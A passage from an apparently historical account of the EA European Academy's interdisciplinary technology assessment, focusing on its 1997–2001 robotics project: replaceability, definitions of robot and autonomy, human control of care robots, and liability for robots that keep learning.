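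The group asked when people outside science have reason to rely on interdisciplinary results. It answered that the results need both scientific quality and social trust. The EA European Academy gives the example of "climategate", a controversy over leaked emails between climate scientists that called the usefulness and quality of climate research as a whole into question.

On the choice of members, the book largely confirms what Decker had written. It also considers interdisciplinary work unsuitable for beginners, and it asks whether a discipline should send someone who holds the prevailing opinion or someone with an unorthodox one, since the choice affects how far the group, other scientists and the public will accept the result. It concedes that no set of criteria can replace the judgement of the person who puts the team together, whose work it compares to a sports manager's. The virtues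 it looks for in members include patience and a willingness to follow another discipline's way of thinking. Because personal trust also matters, the book holds that interdisciplinary cooperation usually works better over a long period and with the same people. The Akademie's practice fitted poorly with this view, since its groups normally dissolved after one report.

They also describe how a group can reach agreement too easily by splitting up a public problem and dealing only with the parts on which its members agree. The people who brought the problem to the scientists may conclude that the scientists are avoiding it.

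In his 2019 essay in the issue edited by Quante and Rojek, Gethmann returns to the "prediscursive" agreement, the shared assumptions from which a group was supposed to reason. He distinguishes weak from strong interdisciplinarity and assigns groups with transdisciplinary tasks to the strong form, in which it is doubtful whether the participants have any such agreement about their subject. Decker had already suggested in 2007 that a project leader should ask for the agreement openly at the first meetings, because members from many disciplines could not be expected to know that they needed one.

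## Robotics and information technology as subjects of study

The academy's robotics project began with a preliminary study in 1997 and ended with a book in 2001. It is the academy's best-documented project, thanks mainly to Decker's account.

### Why the academy chose robots

From the late 1970s to the mid-1980s, studies of industrial robots dealt with workplace safety and the jobs lost when factories installed them. By the mid-1990s that debate was fading, and politicians had not started a new one. According to Decker, the public was mostly curious. People enjoyed watching robots guide museum visitors or play football, and if anything they were disappointed that real robots performed so much worse than those in films.

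Engineers had meanwhile begun using learning algorithms and new programming techniques to build robots they called autonomous. These robots could move about, usually on wheels, and build a model of their surroundings from cameras and other sensors. They could also learn, for example how to carry out a movement or interpret the model. Some were already on sale, but only for places where everyone nearby knew how they worked. Robots that would encounter bystanders, in railway stations or hospitals, were still laboratory prototypes, which suited Gethmann's wish to assess technologies early.

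Decker set out these reasons after the project had ended, using a scheme for analysing situations that TAMI had since developed. He admits that he was more interested in demonstrating the scheme than in describing the earlier situation correctly. His analysis makes a good case for studying robots, but it is weaker evidence of what persuaded the academy at the time.

Decker credits Gethmann with the project's central question, whether robots can replace human beings. It appears in the subtitle of Decker's preliminary study, *Perspektiven der Robotik* (1997). The reasoning is that people build a robot as a means to their own purpose, and if it fails, they will pursue that purpose in another way. A robot therefore replaces a particular human action, and one can compare the two as means to the same end. Roboticists usually want to replace only some of a person's abilities.

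In a lecture in Vienna, *Im Wettbewerb mit Robotern?* (Decker 2017), Decker listed replacement as only one possible relationship between robots and people. Robots can also supplement human abilities or exceed them.

### Four kinds of replaceability

The preliminary project divided Gethmann's question among the disciplines. Technical replaceability is about whether a robot can do the job. Decker's example is a vacuum-cleaning robot. A buyer might require it to finish the living room within a certain time, reach the whole floor, recharge itself, make little noise and break nothing. The buyer is indirectly comparing the robot with a person pushing a vacuum cleaner.

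Economic replaceability is about whether replacing a person with a robot pays. For a window-cleaning robot, one would calculate how much glass a building needs before the robot costs less than a human cleaner. Suppose a cleaner charges €1.50 per square metre, while a robot costs €20,000 a year to buy and maintain, plus 50 cents per square metre to run. The robot is cheaper above 20,000 square metres a year. If a person still has to do the corners for another 50 cents per square metre, the threshold doubles to 40,000. Decker insists that the calculation include such leftover work. An economist would also have to consider how replacing all window cleaners at once would affect the whole economy.

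Legal replaceability concerns who is responsible when, for instance, a robot bumps into someone. Ethical replaceability concerns whether there are activities, such as nursing or bringing up children, that people should not hand over to a robot even if it could do them. In keeping with the academy's model, the group looked for reasons that anyone could follow, and a general dislike of robots would not have been enough.

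The four kinds overlap. Decker points out that people expect friendliness, communication and understanding from a service, as well as reliability. If a nurse's conversation with a patient is part of washing the patient, it belongs on the technical checklist, and a robot that only washes has not replaced the nurse. Engineers therefore cannot complete the checklist until someone has decided what the activity is for.

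The group took its examples from medicine, where hospitals had both advanced robots and close personal relationships between doctors and patients and between carers and the people they looked after. Visitors might also come across a robot unexpectedly. Health care was economically interesting too, because the state regulates it heavily.

### The group and its vocabulary

The project group had eight members and published its report as the 280-page book *Robotik* (Christaller, Decker and colleagues, 2001). Thomas Christaller worked on artificial intelligence, and Gerd Hirzinger and Gerhard Schweitzer on robotics. The other members were the neurosurgeon Joachim-Michael Gilsbach, the health economist Karl Lauterbach (later Germany's health minister), the lawyer Erich Schweighofer, the philosopher Dieter Sturma, and Decker.

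Hirzinger, one of the experts assessing robots, was also developing them at the robotics institute of the DLR, one of the academy's owners. None of the group's members came from nursing, although the group dealt with care.

The members first had to agree on what a robot was. Even the specialists disagreed, for example about whether to count software agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. An automatic garage door was also hard to classify because, like a robot, it has a sensor, a control unit and a motor. The German engineers' association defined a robot as a reprogrammable manipulator with at least three independent axes, a definition that fits a factory arm.

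The group chose a broader definition, under which robots are sensorimotor machines that extend the human capacity to act. They consist of mechanical and electronic components, sensors and computer-based controls, and have more degrees of freedom and a wider range of behaviour than other machines. This excludes the garage door because it is too simple and software agents because they have no mechanical parts. In a chapter for Gless and Seelmann's *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht* (2016), Decker concedes that the definition includes modern cars and aircraft. A washing machine that detects the amount of laundry and how dirty it is would also be complex enough, so the boundary between robots and other machines shifts as technology advances.

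The phrase about extending the human capacity to act also had moral implications, because it defined the robot as a tool before the group had discussed who should control it.

"Autonomy" was harder because the disciplines already used the word for different things. Engineers called a robot autonomous if it could control its own actions within a certain space. Philosophers and lawyers used the word for persons and what they do. The group kept both meanings and distinguished three levels:

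- Technical autonomy is complex automation that gives a machine some freedom of movement.
- Personal autonomy is a person's ability to form attitudes and act spontaneously, for reasons and in ways that nobody can in principle predict. Planning one's life is a typical case.
- Ideal autonomy would exist if people acted from moral reasons alone, as in Kant's kingdom of ends.

Developers cannot fully predict learning robots either, so the distinction between people and machines has to rest on reasons rather than predictability. In *Robotik in allen Lebenslagen?*, Decker (2022) gives the example of someone who takes a lifebuoy from a yacht. A court will want to know whether this person threw it to a drowning swimmer or sold it at a flea market. A machine, in his view, only calculates within limits that others have set. He adds that nobody should want a service robot with personal autonomy, because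 it would have its own interests and might refuse to serve.

### People set the purposes

The report ends with 16 recommendations for politicians, scientists and the interested public. Decker uses the second, on the place of human beings in the hierarchy of control, to illustrate a chain of argument. This recommendation has three parts. First, people should keep the power to set purposes, and whoever divides decisions between people and robots must respect the ban on treating persons as mere instruments. Second, robots must be controllable, which means transparent, predictable and open to influence, because otherwise people cannot take responsibility for them. Third, when a robot has some discretion of its own, the people affected should know about it and agree, expressly or tacitly. In medical treatment and care, a refusal should count as a veto.

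The reasons came from four disciplines. Suppose a hospital wants a robot to turn bedridden patients at night and decide when to do it. The artificial intelligence researcher describes which decisions the robot makes and when a nurse can step in. The philosopher explains why the hospital may not treat patients merely as objects in an efficient routine. The lawyer works out what counts as consent and what follows from a refusal. The economist weighs the costs and benefits, including the cost of keeping enough nurses for patients who refuse. A reader who rejects the patients' right to refuse the robot can then say whether the moral premise is wrong or the cost is too high.

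The ban on instrumentalisation comes from Kant, who held that one must never treat a person merely as a means. Decker (2008) used this principle in *Caregiving robots and ethical reflection* to judge robots that look after old or sick people.

Tacit consent is the weakest part of the recommendation. A visitor who walks past a robot in a hospital corridor may have agreed to its presence, or may have had no other way to reach the ward. A patient's veto is worth little if the hospital bought the robots to employ fewer nurses, because there may be nobody else to do the work. Some patients with dementia cannot give informed consent.

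Human control can also weaken while the formal rules stay the same. In 2022 Decker described this problem with programs that analyse X-ray images. The doctor officially decides, but increasingly has to justify disagreeing with an accurate program. Decker reports that the roboticist Jochen Steil suggested ethicists should concentrate on this problem and ask whether it is still fair for the doctor to carry full responsibility. A robot that meets all three conditions of controllability could still put its user in this position.

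Decker still presented the recommendation in full in his 2017 lecture, but by then he was studying care robots differently. In the Movemenz project, which looked for ways to help people with dementia stay active, researchers observed life in a care home for ten days. They interviewed people with dementia and the home's managers, and held group discussions with nurses, relatives and volunteers. Experts developed technical options only after this. Decker explained that residents want to live independently, relatives want the best therapy with the greatest possible safety, and nurses are short of time. He concluded that a technical option must be acceptable to all of them.

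The academy's procedure had no place for such a study. Movemenz was meant to help design a technology, so it does not refute the case for having experts assess acceptability. But it identified needs by asking the people who had them, whereas the robotics group relied on its eight members and their guests.

Politicians did eventually ask for advice on the subject. The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for good care* mentions a comprehensive 2018 study by the Bundestag's TAB and an opinion from the same year by Austria's Bioethics Commission on robots in the care of older people. The academy had chosen its topic about twenty years earlier, which supports its claim to have started early but does not show that its report influenced either body.

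### A robot that learns after it is sold

Decker asks whether a manufacturer's liability changes when a robot keeps learning after it is sold, and whether buyers who know nothing about robotics must answer for what their robots have learned. If a lawnmower injures someone because the manufacturer fitted the blade badly, the defect was there when the machine left the factory. But a robot with no defect when it leaves the factory can learn dangerous behaviour in its owner's house, and its developer does not know what it has learned there.

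Liability for harm caused by a robot depends partly on how the law classifies the robot. The lawyer in the group wanted to know whether it most resembled an automaton, a thing, an animal, a person or a vicarious agent (someone a party to a contract uses to carry it out). Under German law, the keeper of a pet can be liable for harm it does even without being at fault, and a party to a contract is liable for the faults of a vicarious agent. The engineers therefore had to describe their machines by the features that determine these categories, which they would not normally have done for other engineers.

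Christaller and colleagues, among others, proposed a "black box", a device that records what a robot does, much like a flight recorder. Decker discusses its use for robots controlled by artificial neural networks. Such a network consists of many connected units, and it learns by changing the numerical weights that determine how signals pass through them. A recording would show which weights had changed and what the robot had done, but not why, because an expert examining the network finds only weights. In a conventional program, the expert can find the rule that made a robotic hand close, for example that the sensors in the thumb and index finger both reported contact.

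The black box could thus help a court establish what happened, but only after the accident. In his 2016 chapter, Decker looked for ways to prevent accidents. A robot could learn in the background and act on what it had learned only after a check, perhaps during routine maintenance. People who know the activity would have to judge the new behaviour, since a maintenance technician cannot tell whether a new way of caring for someone is appropriate. Specialists would also need to test whether the robot could still do what it had learned before, because a neural network can lose abilities when it learns new ones.

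Decker would allow free learning where surprises do little harm. A robot guide may try an unusual route through a museum, but it must not learn to push away children who block its path. Cars could pool their experience so that the manufacturer can check it and update the whole fleet, which would also put the manufacturer in charge of the learning. Even then, a driving style learned from skilled drivers on Scandinavian snow might frighten a driver in Spain. Decker admits that delayed learning must sound absurd to researchers in the field, since rapid adaptation is the main advantage of a learning robot.

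The lawyers in the same volume did not agree on a solution. According to Gless and Seelmann, Herbert Zech saw no immediate need for new liability without fault, except for self-driving vehicles. He thought that if society wanted robots everywhere, it could make manufacturers liable without fault, make users liable without fault and require them to carry insurance, or replace liability with accident insurance.

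The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market from December 2026. It treats software as a product and lists the ability to keep learning after sale among the circumstances for judging whether a product is defective. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them. This resembles the group's demand for controllable robots, but the article gives patients no veto.

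### From copyright to artificial intelligence

The academy's other work on information technology is harder to trace. In 1999 it published papers on copyright in multimedia and on data protection profiles, standard sets of requirements for a type of product. The Springer series later included *Elektronische Signaturen* (2002), on the digital counterpart of a handwritten signature, and *Information und Menschenbild* (2010), on information and the image of the human being. The 2010 paper on "ambient intelligence" concerned computing built into everyday surroundings.

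These subjects range from fairly specific legal problems to how people understand themselves. Decker explained at length why robots deserved a study, but the reasons for choosing these other topics are undocumented, so it is impossible to say whether the academy had a programme for information technology or took up each subject as the occasion arose.

After his time as director, Gethmann returned to the field with *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Forschung* (2021), a book on artificial intelligence in research. It came out of the working group on digital work that he had chaired. His seven co-authors included Peter Buxmann, a specialist in business information systems, the computer scientist Bernhard Humm and the lawyer Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann. The group asked how artificial intelligence was changing science and the work of scientists. Gethmann's old question about replacing human beings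 now applied to the work of researchers like himself and his co-authors.

The format had changed little since *Robotik*. Eight experts from several disciplines again wrote a joint book, which took two and a half years. One of them was Stephan Lingner, Gethmann's co-author on the 1997 climate paper.
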